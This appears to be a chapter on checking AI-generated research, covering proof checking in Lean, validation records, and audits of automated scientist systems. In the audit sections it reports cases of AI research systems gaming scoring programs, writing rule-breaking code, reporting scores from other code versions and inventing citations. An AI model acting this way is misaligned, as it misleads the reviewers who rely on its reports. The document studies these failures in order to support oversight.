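Reviewers also have to decide which hypotheses deserve an experiment, and there may be no clear rule for that. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models could predict researchers' preferences between proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions. Ten researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The team then selected 92 pairs where a researcher was strongly confident in both scores and had put one proposal at least two points above the other on a five-point scale.

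Other researchers' scores agreed with these preferences an estimated 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 did best among the models, at 60%. The other leading models were all within the range expected from guessing, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, even though those two were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents. With only 92 pairs, each score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, so small differences between models mean little.

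Some of the models' errors have identifiable causes. Reversing the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the original question, although they were instructed not to focus on this. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If that figure and the overall 60% come from the same set-up, it was right on only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs. When Baig and colleagues removed the question from the prompt, models' accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by 17 percentage points. Developers may therefore be able to close part of the gap by changing the judge's prompt.

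*TASTE* measures agreement with researchers, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which led to better results. The researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time before the team selected confident judgements made after discussion. Before the discussions, they had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals, or six minutes each. One reader on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. More time and a search tool might change both the researchers' and the models' scores. For now, the results give a laboratory little reason to let a model choose its experiments alone.

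### Completing a workflow and establishing a result

*Workflow Closure Is Not Scientific Closure in Auto-Research Systems* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) argues that many automated systems treat finishing the work as if it established the result. A system achieves *workflow closure* when it can go from an idea through experiments and writing to evaluation without human help, using its own evaluations to decide what to do next. *Scientific closure* also requires several aims that the system can't reduce to one score, independent validation, and a way for other researchers to challenge, reuse and build on the result.

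A system might run an analysis for the ZAP70 hypothesis, write a paper and rate its own paper 9 out of 10. That completes the workflow, but scientific closure would also require tests and criticism that the system doesn't control.

Wang and colleagues examined 21 systems that use language models to carry out a research cycle. Fifteen relied entirely on evaluators the team classed as internal, such as self-review, models from the same family or benchmark scores. The other six went beyond these. For example, AutoResearchClaw checks citations, ARIS uses reviews by different models, and the developers of The AI Scientist submitted papers to a workshop. None of the six fully met the team's standard, which requires independent validation to determine what the system keeps, revises or rejects.

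The count of 15 depends partly on treating benchmark scores as internal. It includes AIDE, which uses benchmark results to search for better programs. Yet Wang and colleagues describe ERA, which searches for programs that score well on public leaderboards, as subject to an external constraint. The difference between the two is hard to see. If a system can't alter a benchmark or see its answers, a high score is external evidence that the program performs well on that benchmark, though not evidence for the system's explanation of why the program works. The count therefore isn't limited to models that certify their own claims.

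The selection also left out systems built for particular laboratories or scientific fields, and Wang and colleagues warn against reading the figures as rates for all uses of language models in science. They discuss some of the excluded systems as contrasts. In Robin, a drug candidate counts as validated only after a laboratory test confirms it, and CRISPR-GPT, which helps design gene-editing experiments, requires an expert's approval at critical steps. Developers can therefore automate much of the work without letting the system certify the result.

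### When internal checks help

External tests are too slow and expensive to run after every small change. Wang and colleagues accept that quick development needs internal checks, and object only when people substitute them for external ones.

Some internal checks improve results. POPPER validated several times as many false hypotheses about interleukin-2 without its relevance checker, which is itself a language model. In LaunderBench, GPT-4o labeled poorly sourced claims, and nearly all the misleading answers were prevented when the researchers attached those labels to its summaries. In both cases the model answered a narrow question, and the software passed the answer to the next step.

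Extra computation can also help. Fable 5's score on TASTE rose from 48% at low reasoning effort to 60% at the highest setting, and it improved by a similar amount when it scored one proposal at a time. But no other model tested improved in both formats, so a developer can't assume that a longer review will be better.

Checks are easier to trust when they have a measurable target. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve use language models to write programs, which other software then runs and scores. A persuasive explanation can't change that score, and for mathematics a proof checker is an even stricter test. The target must still be right, and someone outside the process should choose it where possible. Yang, Yin and Wu (2026) warn in *Discovery Foundation Models* that the process can confirm itself when one model writes the code, chooses the measure, creates the test and interprets the result.

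The software can also detect some of a model's errors without knowing the correct answer. It asks the model in one conversation whether switching off ZAP70 lowers interleukin-2 release, and in another whether it fails to lower it. If the model says yes both times, at least one answer is wrong. Consistent answers are only weak evidence that the model is right, because it could be making the same mistake in both conversations.

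Separating the producer and reviewer roles should make a review more useful, even when the same model fills both. The reviewer could receive the question and raw data, do its own analysis, and only then see the producer's conclusion. Given what Kawada and Kellis found about proposed answers, this should reduce the influence of that conclusion on the review. It won't remove a mistake that both instances would make independently, so it is also sensible to use a different model family for the reviewer.

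### How one check can differ from another

Yang and colleagues point out that independence comes in degrees. Two reviewers may use the same underlying model, for example, and a second laboratory may repeat the first one's flawed procedure. They recommend stating how a check differs from the original work instead of counting the checkers, and name six possible differences. Here is what each might mean for ZAP70:

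| What differs | Example | Error that it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Cells from new donors | A chance result in the first group |
| Model family | A reviewer from another developer | A mistake common to the producer's family |
| Instrument | Another way to measure interleukin-2 | A faulty detector |
| Protocol | Another way to switch off the gene | A side effect of the first method |
| Analysis | Separately written code and rules for excluding cells | A result that depends on those choices |
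| Institution | A laboratory with no stake in the claim | Local habits or pressure for a positive result |

A model from another developer that only reads the ZAP70 report differs in one row. It may identify a weak argument, but it can't discover a faulty detector whose readings look normal. A new laboratory that uses new cells but gives its data to the original model for analysis has the opposite weakness.

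Changing one thing can be enough if that thing is the source of the problem. For example, the human reanalysis of Robin's ripasudil experiment used the same data and still showed how much the result depended on which cells were counted.

The stakes should determine how many of these differences a claim needs. Yang and colleagues suggest that a speculative idea can stay in a system's memory with its uncertainty marked, while a claim that would change laboratory practice needs stronger and more independent tests. They also recommend recording predictions before the results arrive, so that any later change to fit the data leaves a trace.

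Wang and colleagues propose a *validator provenance record*, which records who or what validated the claim, their relationship to the producer, the evidence they examined, and whether the verdict changed what the system did next. An entry for ZAP70 might show readers why the approval deserves little weight: "Reviewed by a second copy of the same model, which saw the report and run 0147 but no failed runs. No change to the claim."

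A laboratory could also run its own test of a second checker by giving it false claims that the first checker passed. If the second checker passes 45 out of 50, it adds very little, but if it passes only 15 and still accepts most of the true claims, it is worth having.

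## What a proof checker can certify

In mathematics, a language model can certify its own work without anyone having to trust the model. It writes a proof in a formal language, and a separate program checks every step. That program isn't a language model, so persuasive wording can't affect the result, and it doesn't have the blind spots that related models share.

### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. It is the most popular language of its kind among mathematicians, according to Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*. Here is a complete Lean theorem:

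```
theorem swap (A B : Prop) : A ∧ B → B ∧ A :=
  fun h => ⟨h.right, h.left⟩
```

The first line is the statement that, for any propositions A and B, if "A and B" is true, then "B and A" is true. The second line is the proof. It takes a proof `h` of "A and B", which contains a proof of each half, and returns those two proofs in the opposite order. If the second line kept the original order, Lean would reject it, because it would have a proof of A where the statement requires a proof of B.

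The part of Lean that makes this decision is called the *kernel*. *Lean*, a set of MIT lecture notes (Subramanian, 2026), describes the design as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proofs. It doesn't matter where a proof comes from. The encyclopedia article *Lean (proof assistant)* gives three proofs of one theorem, one of which is a single command that searches for a proof automatically.

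A valid proof found on the thousandth attempt is also just as good as one found on the first, whereas a small p-value is weaker evidence if it took many attempts to get. Repeated attempts are a danger only if the model can change the statement being proved or find a bug in the checker's kernel.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an internal model on 372 mathematical problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, and that OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced Lean versions of many of the proofs. About 45% of the papers came with some Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean.

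A day after releasing 722 manuscripts, OpenAI withdrew three of them because of a sign error. The error broke an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). None of the three had been formalised, according to Xena.

Lean would have rejected the faulty argument if somebody had translated it faithfully. But the three withdrawals are weak evidence that formalisation works, because they all stem from one error. About 55% of the papers had no Lean code, so a single error would probably have been in one of those even if formalisation had no effect. A better reason to trust the formal proofs is that Lean's kernel checks every step.

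The 45% figure also overstates how many main results Lean has certified. Xena found that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had never said that the code covered every main theorem.

A more recent release has a similar gap. In December, OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which says that a space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere must have the standard sphere's smooth structure. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that Lean accepted one counterexample, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. The release's six manuscripts also claim that infinitely many such spaces exist, but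 the theorem Lean accepted doesn't cover that claim.

### What people still have to check

The kernel checks the proof of a formal statement, so a person has to check that the statement means what the paper says. Xena gives this version of Fermat's Last Theorem, for all natural numbers $a$, $b$, $c$ and $n$:

$$n\ge 3\;\rightarrow\;a^n+b^n\ne c^n$$

The statement looks right, but Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and $0^3+0^3=0^3$, so it is false and has no valid proof. Mistakes that make a statement too weak are more dangerous, because a model can prove the weakened version. For example, if someone accidentally limited the theorem to positive whole numbers below 1, it would be trivially true because there are no such numbers.

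Reading the formal statement can take a lot of work. The Xena blog describes a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite groups, whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The blogger hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully. Four days after OpenAI's October release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that its formal statements matched the original problems. If the same model wrote the proof and the formal statement, its translation of the problem is still self-certified until somebody else reads it.

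Lean also doesn't check the written argument in a paper. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that a model translating an argument into Lean can change it until Lean accepts the result. They report that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, doesn't correspond to the written proof. The theorem is still proved if the formal statement is right, but anyone who wants to reuse the written argument has to check it separately. They also show that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose, though a person can still check a particular paper.

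Somebody also has to check the assumptions, because a Lean file can add its own axioms or use `sorry` to leave a gap in a proof. Lean can list the axioms behind any theorem. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* (2026) describes a website's audit of its own 26 Lean files. Six kernels accepted all 26, but thirteen statements on the site claimed more than the files proved. The newest version of Lean also listed an additional axiom for eight theorems, which was harmless because Lean's own library had started to prove a basic fact in a different way. This is only one small site, but the errors were in the prose people wrote about the proofs, as one would expect.

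The kernel is software and can have bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a problem about sequences of whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the proof exploited a bug in the kernel and that the developers had a fix within an hour of the bug report. The false proof also passed a week-old version of an independent checker called nanoda, which had a different bug. Using two separately written checkers is much safer than using one, but only if both are up to date.

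Lean now comes with four additional kernels. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, reports that Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, and a proof that it is consistent, under Joachim Breitner's close supervision. The official kernel checked that proof, so readers don't have to trust Claude, although bugs in the compiler are still possible. When an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November, mathematicians used con-leche to recheck it. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, writes that he has never seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless asked to.

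A formal proof in Lean shows which earlier theorems it uses, but not which paper the model got its main idea from, so it can't establish who deserves credit for that idea. OpenAI has promised better citations in future releases. For now, outsiders have little evidence of where the ideas came from, because only ten of the October proofs came with the prompts and a summary of the model's attempts, according to Leech and colleagues.

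### From accepted assumptions to a scientific conclusion

Medvedev and colleagues extend this method to empirical science. A model proposes a mathematical description of the problem, lists its assumptions and writes a Lean proof of the answer. After Lean accepts the proof, a scientist reads the assumptions and the conclusion, and approves or rejects each one. If the scientist rejects any, the model tries again.

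In their simplest task, a box holds 50 balls, each black or white. Someone draws ten balls, all black, and doesn't put them back. In similar boxes, 75% of the balls are black on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. How likely is the next ball to be black?

These numbers aren't enough to determine the answer. Both models in the test, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, also assumed that the number of black balls per box follows a *beta-binomial distribution*, a common choice for such counts. It has two parameters, $a$ and $b$. The mean requires $a/(a+b)=0.75$, and the standard deviation requires

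$$\frac{0.75\times 0.25}{50}\cdot\frac{a+b+50}{a+b+1}=0.1^2$$

Solving the two equations gives $a=21.3$ and $b=7.1$. Under this distribution, each black draw adds 1 to $a$, so the probability that the next ball is black is

$$\frac{a+10}{a+b+10}=\frac{31.3}{38.4}=\frac{313}{384}\approx 0.815$$

Lean checked the whole derivation. The scientist had to read 23 of the 363 lines in Claude's proof and 24 of the 289 in GPT's.

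Changing the assumption in those few lines can change the answer considerably. Suppose about 14% of the boxes contain only black balls and the rest contain 35 or 36 black ones. The mean and standard deviation are almost the same as before. But after ten black balls in a row, the box is probably all black, and the chance that the next ball is black rises to about 96%. Lean would accept a correct derivation of either answer, so choosing between 82% and 96% requires knowing how the boxes were filled.

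The same thing happened in a harder task, estimating the number of fish in a lake from simulated surveys. Claude's main estimate was about 5,900 fish, but its estimates under other assumptions about how easy the fish are to detect ranged from about 2,800 to 17,000. GPT's estimate was about 3,400, with an interval of 2,554 to 4,399, both calculated outside Lean. Medvedev and colleagues count both models' answers as correct, each with an accepted proof. A reader who saw only one answer might easily take "checked in Lean" to mean that the number of fish was settled.

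Across the four tasks, the scientist usually had to read about 30 lines and never more than 97. This reduces the reading, but the scientist has to be able to read Lean. The tasks were also small, and the experiment didn't measure how often a reviewer would approve a bad assumption.

For the ZAP70 claim, the premises might be that the drop in interleukin-2 release is between 25% and 55%, that the treatment switched off only ZAP70, and that the donors' cells are typical of human T cells. Lean could then certify that switching off ZAP70 lowers release by at least 20%. Only a laboratory can test the first premise. If the detector was faulty, that premise and the conclusion could both be false, even though the proof would still be valid.

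### Claims that later evidence can defeat

A mathematical theorem stays proved under the same axioms, but a new experiment can undermine a scientific claim without exposing a mistake in the earlier reasoning. To allow for this, He and Liu (2026) designed Lara, the language for research claims in *Beyond Natural Language*, to keep a valid piece of support separate from the claim it supports. If one method scores 0.74 and another 0.71, and an audit finds that the comparison was unfair, 0.74 is still larger than 0.71, but the scores no longer justify the claim that the first method is better.

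In Lara, an author writes down the claims, the evidence, the arguments that connect them and any known objections. A program starts by accepting every argument that nobody has challenged. It then rejects the arguments that those defeat, accepts any argument whose challengers have all been defeated, and repeats this until nothing changes. Each claim ends with one of four statuses:

| Status | Meaning | ZAP70 example |
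|---|---|---|
| Justified | A complete argument survives every objection | The drop is large enough, and the objections have answers |
| Defeated | Complete arguments exist, but objections defeat all of them | The treatment also switched off a second gene |
| Contested | No argument wins, and at least one is undecided | Two laboratories' arguments contradict each other |
| Gap | There is no complete argument | Nobody has shown that the experiment had enough donors |

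In He and Liu's main example, a paper claims that a new method is more accurate. The rules require evidence that the improvement also holds on other kinds of data. The first version of the file lacks that evidence, so the claim is a gap. The second version includes it, along with an objection that the improvement vanished in another experiment when the data changed. The objection defeats the claim, but the comparison of 0.74 with 0.71 is still justified.

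The failed experiment was in the file both times, but it only counted once somebody declared it as an objection. If the second version had omitted that declaration, the program would have marked the claim "justified" despite the contrary result in its record. He and Liu state that the program can't check whether a measurement is accurate or whether a formal claim matches its prose, so a "justified" claim can still be false.

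The word "certificate" can also mean much less than a Lean proof. The Eureka system breaks a long research problem into smaller tasks, each with its own conditions for acceptance. In *Eureka*, Wong, Cui and colleagues (2026) report that the system completed all 170 test tasks and issued 3,948 acceptance certificates, and that they never saw it accept a result without one. This shows that the software followed its own rules, but how much a certificate establishes depends on the conditions set for that task.

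Eureka's work on the Riemann hypothesis shows how narrow a certified result can be. The system produced a candidate certificate that a certain quantity stays positive up to 0.345, 99.55% of the way to a threshold of about 0.347. Wong and colleagues say plainly that this result doesn't prove the hypothesis, though the percentage might suggest that a proof was close. They also note that some of Eureka's results in theoretical physics have passed internal checks but still need external or formal review.

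## Auditing a finished study from its records

No kernel can check a study in biology or machine learning, but if the system that ran it kept its sources, code and results, somebody outside the system can compare the final claims with those records. This kind of audit examines what a system did in one study, whereas the earlier survey of 21 systems covered their designs.

### From a list of claims to a set of counts

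Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim*, describe such a procedure, which they applied to their own system, XCIENTIST, and to three others. An auditor could use it on any study that left records:

1. List the claims that the study presents as established. Leave out plans, hypotheses and withdrawn claims, and merge repeats.
2. Decide which links each claim needs: from source to idea, from idea to code, or from experiment to conclusion.
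3. Fix a budget for how much searching each claim will get.
4. Label each link as supported, drifted or unverifiable.
5. Report the number of links with each label separately.

It is best to fix the budget before opening the records, because otherwise the auditor may search harder on claims they already doubt.

Suppose a finished study reports that switching off ZAP70 lowers interleukin-2 release in human T cells. Its stated reason for the experiment is that an earlier paper reported the same effect in mice.

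| Link | Drifted if | Unverifiable if |
|---|---|---|
| Source to idea | The paper reports only a correlation | The record holds only the system's own summary of the paper |
| Idea to code | The script compared cells with high and low ZAP70, and nobody switched the gene off | The script exists, but nothing shows that it produced the result |
| Experiment to conclusion | The cells came from mice | The results file is missing |

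A claim needs a link only if its wording depends on that link. If a study changes its method halfway through, the claim hasn't drifted as long as the description and conclusion change too. A link with both a confirmed mismatch and a missing record counts as drifted.

In the XCIENTIST audit, a language model extracted the claims, searched the files and proposed the labels, with quotations as evidence. Programs then recalculated the numbers and checked that the quotations were real. They also rejected support that was only a report repeating its own assertion. To link an idea to code, the model needed both the code and evidence that it had run. This is stricter than provenance coverage, which requires only a complete path to a source.

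### XCIENTIST's contracts and drift rates

XCIENTIST reviews literature, designs a method, tests it and writes a report. For each stage of an experiment, it writes a *validation contract* that lists the inputs, the permitted operations, the required outputs and the acceptance checks. A worker agent does the task and a separate validator checks the results. If the validator rejects them, the worker must make repairs before the next stage. The code must let each component of the new method be switched off, and the plan calls for one test per component, with only that component off, to see what it contributes.

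Some of these tests can still be missing when a study ends. In one study, XCIENTIST designed a memory system for language-model agents. Its final version raised a score for agreement with reference answers from 0.306 to 0.391 and cut the text processed per question by 64%. The records lacked matching tests for some components, so the final claim is only that the whole system works better.

In another study, the task was to improve traffic forecasts by adding corrections to an existing model, Graph WaveNet. But the code in XCIENTIST's first version replaced Graph WaveNet, and its forecasts were worse. Attributing the worse forecasts to added corrections would have been claim drift. The design history recorded the replacement, however, and later versions restored the original model.

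The audit's drift rate combines confirmed mismatches with missing evidence. If $N$ claims need a particular kind of link, $D$ of those links have drifted and $U$ are unverifiable, then

$$\text{drift rate}=\frac{D+U}{N}$$

In the memory study, 43 of XCIENTIST's claims needed a link from source to idea. One had drifted and four were unverifiable, and counting both kinds gives a rate of 5/43, or 11.6%. The separate counts matter because five confirmed mismatches and no missing records would have given the same rate. If the labels are correct, between 1/43 (2.3%) and 5/43 (11.6%) of the claims have a mismatch.

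Wang and colleagues compared the four systems on agent memory, traffic forecasting and neural networks that solve heat equations. XCIENTIST had the lowest drift rate for all three kinds of link on each of the three tasks. The table adds up the published counts, where one record is one claim with one kind of link. The low end of each range assumes every unverifiable link is sound, and the high end assumes every one has drifted.

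| System | Records | Drifted | Unverifiable | Possible share drifted | The same after a second look |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCIENTIST | 362 | 3 | 26 | 0.8–8.0% | 1.1–1.9% |
| EvoScientist | 111 | 1 | 56 | 0.9–51.4% | 8.1–16.2% |
| InternAgent-1.5 | 111 | 6 | 65 | 5.4–64.0% | 14.4–22.5% |
| The AI Scientist, version 2 | 122 | 7 | 51 | 5.7–47.5% | 18.9–24.6% |

Under the fixed budget, 7.2% of XCIENTIST's records were unverifiable, compared with 41.8% to 58.6% for the other systems. Missing evidence accounts for about 93% of the gap between XCIENTIST's overall drift rate and that of the other three combined. XCIENTIST and EvoScientist had almost the same share of confirmed mismatches (0.8% and 0.9%). The first audit therefore shows that XCIENTIST's claims were easier to check, but not that they were more often right.

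### The second look and the human review

GPT-6 Astra then reassessed all 198 unverifiable records, with web access and a wider search for evidence. It found support for 135 and mismatches in 35, and couldn't resolve the other 28. Only one of XCIENTIST's 26 records had drifted, compared with 34 of the other systems' 172.

The ranges for XCIENTIST and the other systems overlapped after the first audit, but not after a model reassessed the records marked unverifiable. This is some evidence that XCIENTIST's claims also match their records more often, though it depends heavily on that one model's labels. The model reassessed only the unverifiable records, so any link that the first audit wrongly labeled as supported kept that label.

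In the second look, GPT-6 Astra found support for 113 of the other systems' 172 records first judged unverifiable, so the first search had missed much of the existing evidence. The auditors had designed XCIENTIST's files themselves but had to write software to read each of the other systems' files. The fixed-budget rates may therefore partly measure how well that software could find evidence.

People also reviewed 20 selected records and kept 14 of the automated labels. All six changes were to "supported":

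| Automated label | Records reviewed | Labels kept |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 5 | 5 |
| Drifted | 5 | 4 |
| Unverifiable | 10 | 5 |

The reviewers could look for evidence that the automated audit didn't have, so these figures don't measure agreement on the same material. In one case, they found the records of two completed runs and matched the code fingerprints, which linked each result to the right method. When an audit labels a claim "unverifiable", it therefore makes sense to ask for more records rather than reject the claim.

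A drift rate also gives misleading and trivial mismatches the same weight. The AI Scientist claimed that a training adjustment helped slightly on one heat problem and hurt on two others, when its results showed the reverse. XCIENTIST reported improvements of 1.06–1.75% when the correct figures were 1.05–1.76%. This error would not mislead anyone, but it also counts as one drifted claim.

### Judging each system on its own claims

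Another weakness of the comparison is that XCIENTIST's developers designed the audit around the three kinds of link their system is built to record. That doesn't make the counts wrong, but an outside team might have chosen other links or other studies.

Each system was also judged on its own claims, so a system that makes many easy claims can get a low drift rate even if its few important claims lack support. XCIENTIST had about three times as many records as any other system. Some totals are very small. InternAgent-1.5 had only three claims that needed a source in the heat-equation study, so changing one label would change its rate by 33 percentage points.

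A fairer test would give every system the same question, run each system several times, and ask outsiders to select the main claims without knowing which system wrote them. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their audit can't show how often drift occurs across independent runs, or whether the contracts caused the difference.

### Google's Chain-of-Evidence audit

Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *ScientistOne*, propose a standard called Chain-of-Evidence, which requires every claim to have a recorded path back to its evidence. They also built a research system, ScientistOne, to meet the standard, and an audit that works on finished papers from any system. The standard covers four kinds of claim, but the audit tests only three of them directly:

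| Claim | Evidence that the standard requires | Check in the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Citation | A real paper that agrees with the description of it | Look up the reference in scholarly databases |
| Number | A recorded output, such as a line in a log | Rerun the code and compare the main score |
| Method | Code that does what the paper describes | Ask language models to compare the paper with the code |
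| Conclusion | Supporting claims and sound reasoning | None |

The citation check covers only whether citations are valid. The fourth check is for code that breaks the task's rules, for example by exploiting the program that computes the score.

Some scores vary between runs, so the audit runs the scoring program five times. With an average score $\bar{s}$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, the permitted relative difference from the paper's score is

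$$\max\left(1\%,\;\frac{3\sigma}{|\bar{s}|}\right)$$

If the reruns average 50 with a standard deviation of 0.4, the tolerance is 2.4%, and a reported score between 48.8 and 51.2 passes. This tolerance keeps a paper from failing because of random variation, but a false claim of a 2% improvement could also pass.

The team ran five systems three times each on five problems in computer systems, such as reducing the cost of moving data between cloud providers. This produced 75 papers. The score check leaves out one problem because its score depends on hardware speed.

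| System | Scores that matched | Papers with rule-breaking code | References not found | Methods that matched the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist, version 2 | 5 of 12 | 10 of 15 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 196 | 3 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 42 of 201 | 5 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 1 of 15 | 21 of 222 | 12 of 15 |
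| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 |

The four checks measure different things, so a system that passes one may do badly on another. Nearly all of DeepScientist's scores matched, but a fifth of its references didn't exist and most of its method descriptions were wrong.

The reasons for the failures matter as much as the counts. In four of The AI Scientist's seven score failures, the paper reported a score from a different version of the code. In one case, the final solution scored 22.79 but the paper reported 25.39. Some of AutoResearchClaw's failures occurred because the rerun lacked helper files the code needed, so the reported scores might have been genuine. Its three missing references were all the same real paper, listed under the wrong title in three manuscripts, whereas DeepScientist's model had produced references from memory.

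Like XCIENTIST's developers, Meng and colleagues audited their own system alongside its competitors. They also had to adapt the competitors to the test problems. They advise against comparing The AI Scientist, which normally trains neural networks, with the others on rule-breaking or on how well its methods match its code, because the adaptation affected both. People confirmed the problems that the first three automated checks flagged, but this doesn't show how many problems those checks missed. For example, one DeepScientist solution exploited the scoring program, but only two of five model judges flagged it, so the audit counted it as clean.

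ScientistOne has a claim verifier that compares each claim with its stated evidence before the paper is finished. The verifier still missed one serious error. A generated paper described a "hybrid neuro-symbolic solver" guided by a language model, but the code was a fixed routing procedure that never called one. *Science One Framework* (Meng and Pfister, 2026), a blog post about the project, gives almost the same phrase as an example of what the competing systems wrote. Unless a competitor also used it, the post misattributes the error reported in the ScientistOne paper.

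An automated reviewer rejected some ScientistOne papers, and Meng and colleagues attribute this to exaggerations such as "near-optimal" that the claim verifier doesn't fully catch. An auditor who used only the four checks would also miss these exaggerations, because none of the checks covers conclusions.

### What logs and code add to the paper

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested whether records help an auditor. They looked for four faults in studies by two AI systems: choosing easy benchmarks, letting test data leak into training, misusing performance measures, and choosing which result to report by its score on the test data. They had 200 examples for each fault, half of them faulty. The same language model judged each study from the paper alone, and again with the logs and code.

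| | Paper alone | Paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty studies flagged | 47.0% | 78.3% |
| Sound studies flagged | 44.3% | 30.0% |
| Overall accuracy | 51.4% | 74.0% |

The model did little better than guessing when it had only the paper. A fault such as selective reporting can be hard to detect from the paper, which may not mention the omitted runs. Access to the logs and code raised the detection rate for that fault from 32% to 67%.

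False alarms would still be a problem in practice. If 20 of 100 studies had a fault, the auditor would flag about 16 of them and 24 of the sound studies, at the rates measured with logs and code. The model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, is now old. The team also planted some of the faults by editing the code and logs, so natural faults could be easier or harder to find.

False alarms can be much rarer on a narrower question. *ReproBridge* (2026) compared two AI auditors, Codex and Claude, with two-person checks of 818 task outcomes from eight machine-learning papers. People judged 39 outcomes invalid. Codex missed eight of these and Claude missed 15. Each wrongly flagged four of the 779 valid outcomes.

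Human reviewers find problems in such records too. Tang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *FARS*, gave volunteers the code, logs and raw outputs behind machine-learning papers that an automated system had written. The volunteers flagged integrity problems, such as invented citations or results they couldn't verify, in 39 of 140 papers. Only 47 of the 282 reviews contained such a flag, so at least 31 of the 39 papers were flagged by just one reviewer. Every reviewer had the records, so the study can't show how many problems they would have missed without them.

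### Records that agree on a wrong answer

An audit of records can fail when every record contains the same error. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Dong (2026) built small studies, each with a program, a log, a results file and a report. In some, these files disagreed. In others, Dong changed the result by 5% or multiplied it by 1,000, and wrote the same wrong value into the log, the results file and the report.

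| | Mismatched files | Same wrong value everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Studies | 49 | 25 |
| Flagged by a program that traces each number to its source | 49 | 0 |
| Flagged by a language model | Not a separate test | 23 |

The model's instructions included the program's findings, so its results on the mismatched files don't show what it could do by itself. On the consistent errors, it usually worked out the answer from the code and saw that the reported value was wrong. Two of its 23 flags rested on faulty calculations. Working out answers from the code would be much harder with larger programs, and an auditor would then do better to rerun the code. However, rerunning missed four faults where the outputs were so close to zero that the software's default tolerance exceeded the error.

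The model also flagged 12 of 74 studies that were meant to be correct. A model that reviewed those 12 flags for Dong judged that eight identified real mistakes in how the test had been built. This is a reason to read an auditor's apparent false alarms before counting them as errors.

The instructions also affect what the model flags. In a separate test on scientific code, the model flagged 69% of correct programs when its task described the whole research problem, and 36% when the task described only the step that the program had to solve. With the narrower description, however, it also flagged fewer of the defective programs, 73% instead of 88%. An auditor should keep the instructions fixed, along with the budget.

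### How long an audit takes

In *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference*, Dong, Zhang and Zheng (2026) used AI agents to check 133 tables and figures from 36 papers. Each agent had at most 30 minutes per table or figure. In later repeats on ten of the papers, an audit took a median of 40.1 minutes of agent time per paper and never more than an hour. People also had to compare the generated plots with the originals, approve every request to the authors and decide when a problem was solved.

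Speed came partly from leaving some results unconfirmed. In the first round, 85 of the 133 checks were unsuccessful, but the agents judged that 68 of these required no action from the authors, for example because an experiment could take too long to run or use private data. Three of the 48 successful checks still led to a request for clarification or repair. The conference eventually closed all 20 issues it raised, although in some cases nobody had fully reproduced the result.

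Authors can save an auditor time by stating which command produces each result, how long it takes and how closely a rerun should match. When authors gave this information on a form, the agents asked for author action in 58% of assessments, compared with 72% when the form was blank. The authors' explanations may have prevented some unnecessary requests, but an agent could also accept a poor excuse. In three repeats with the same completed forms, the agents asked for action on 22, 25 and 21 of the same 39 results, so a single audit isn't enough to establish which results need attention.

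## Testing the hypothesis outside the system

A claim can be false even if an audit finds that every record agrees with it. To test the claim, somebody has to compare it with evidence the system didn't produce. The easiest test is to check whether the system can predict findings that scientists have already published, and the most demanding is to have an independent laboratory repeat a new experiment.

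### Rediscovering later findings

In a backtest, a developer gives a system only papers published before a cutoff date, then compares its predictions with later papers. *Sibyl*, a 2026 conference paper, describes a backtest on X-ray binaries, in which a neutron star or black hole pulls gas from a companion star. The system made 60 predictions from papers published before 2015. One was that neutron stars with stronger magnetic fields are fainter at radio wavelengths. Later publications confirmed 11 of the 60, or 18%. They refuted or weakened another four and only partly tested 22, and nobody had tested the other 23.

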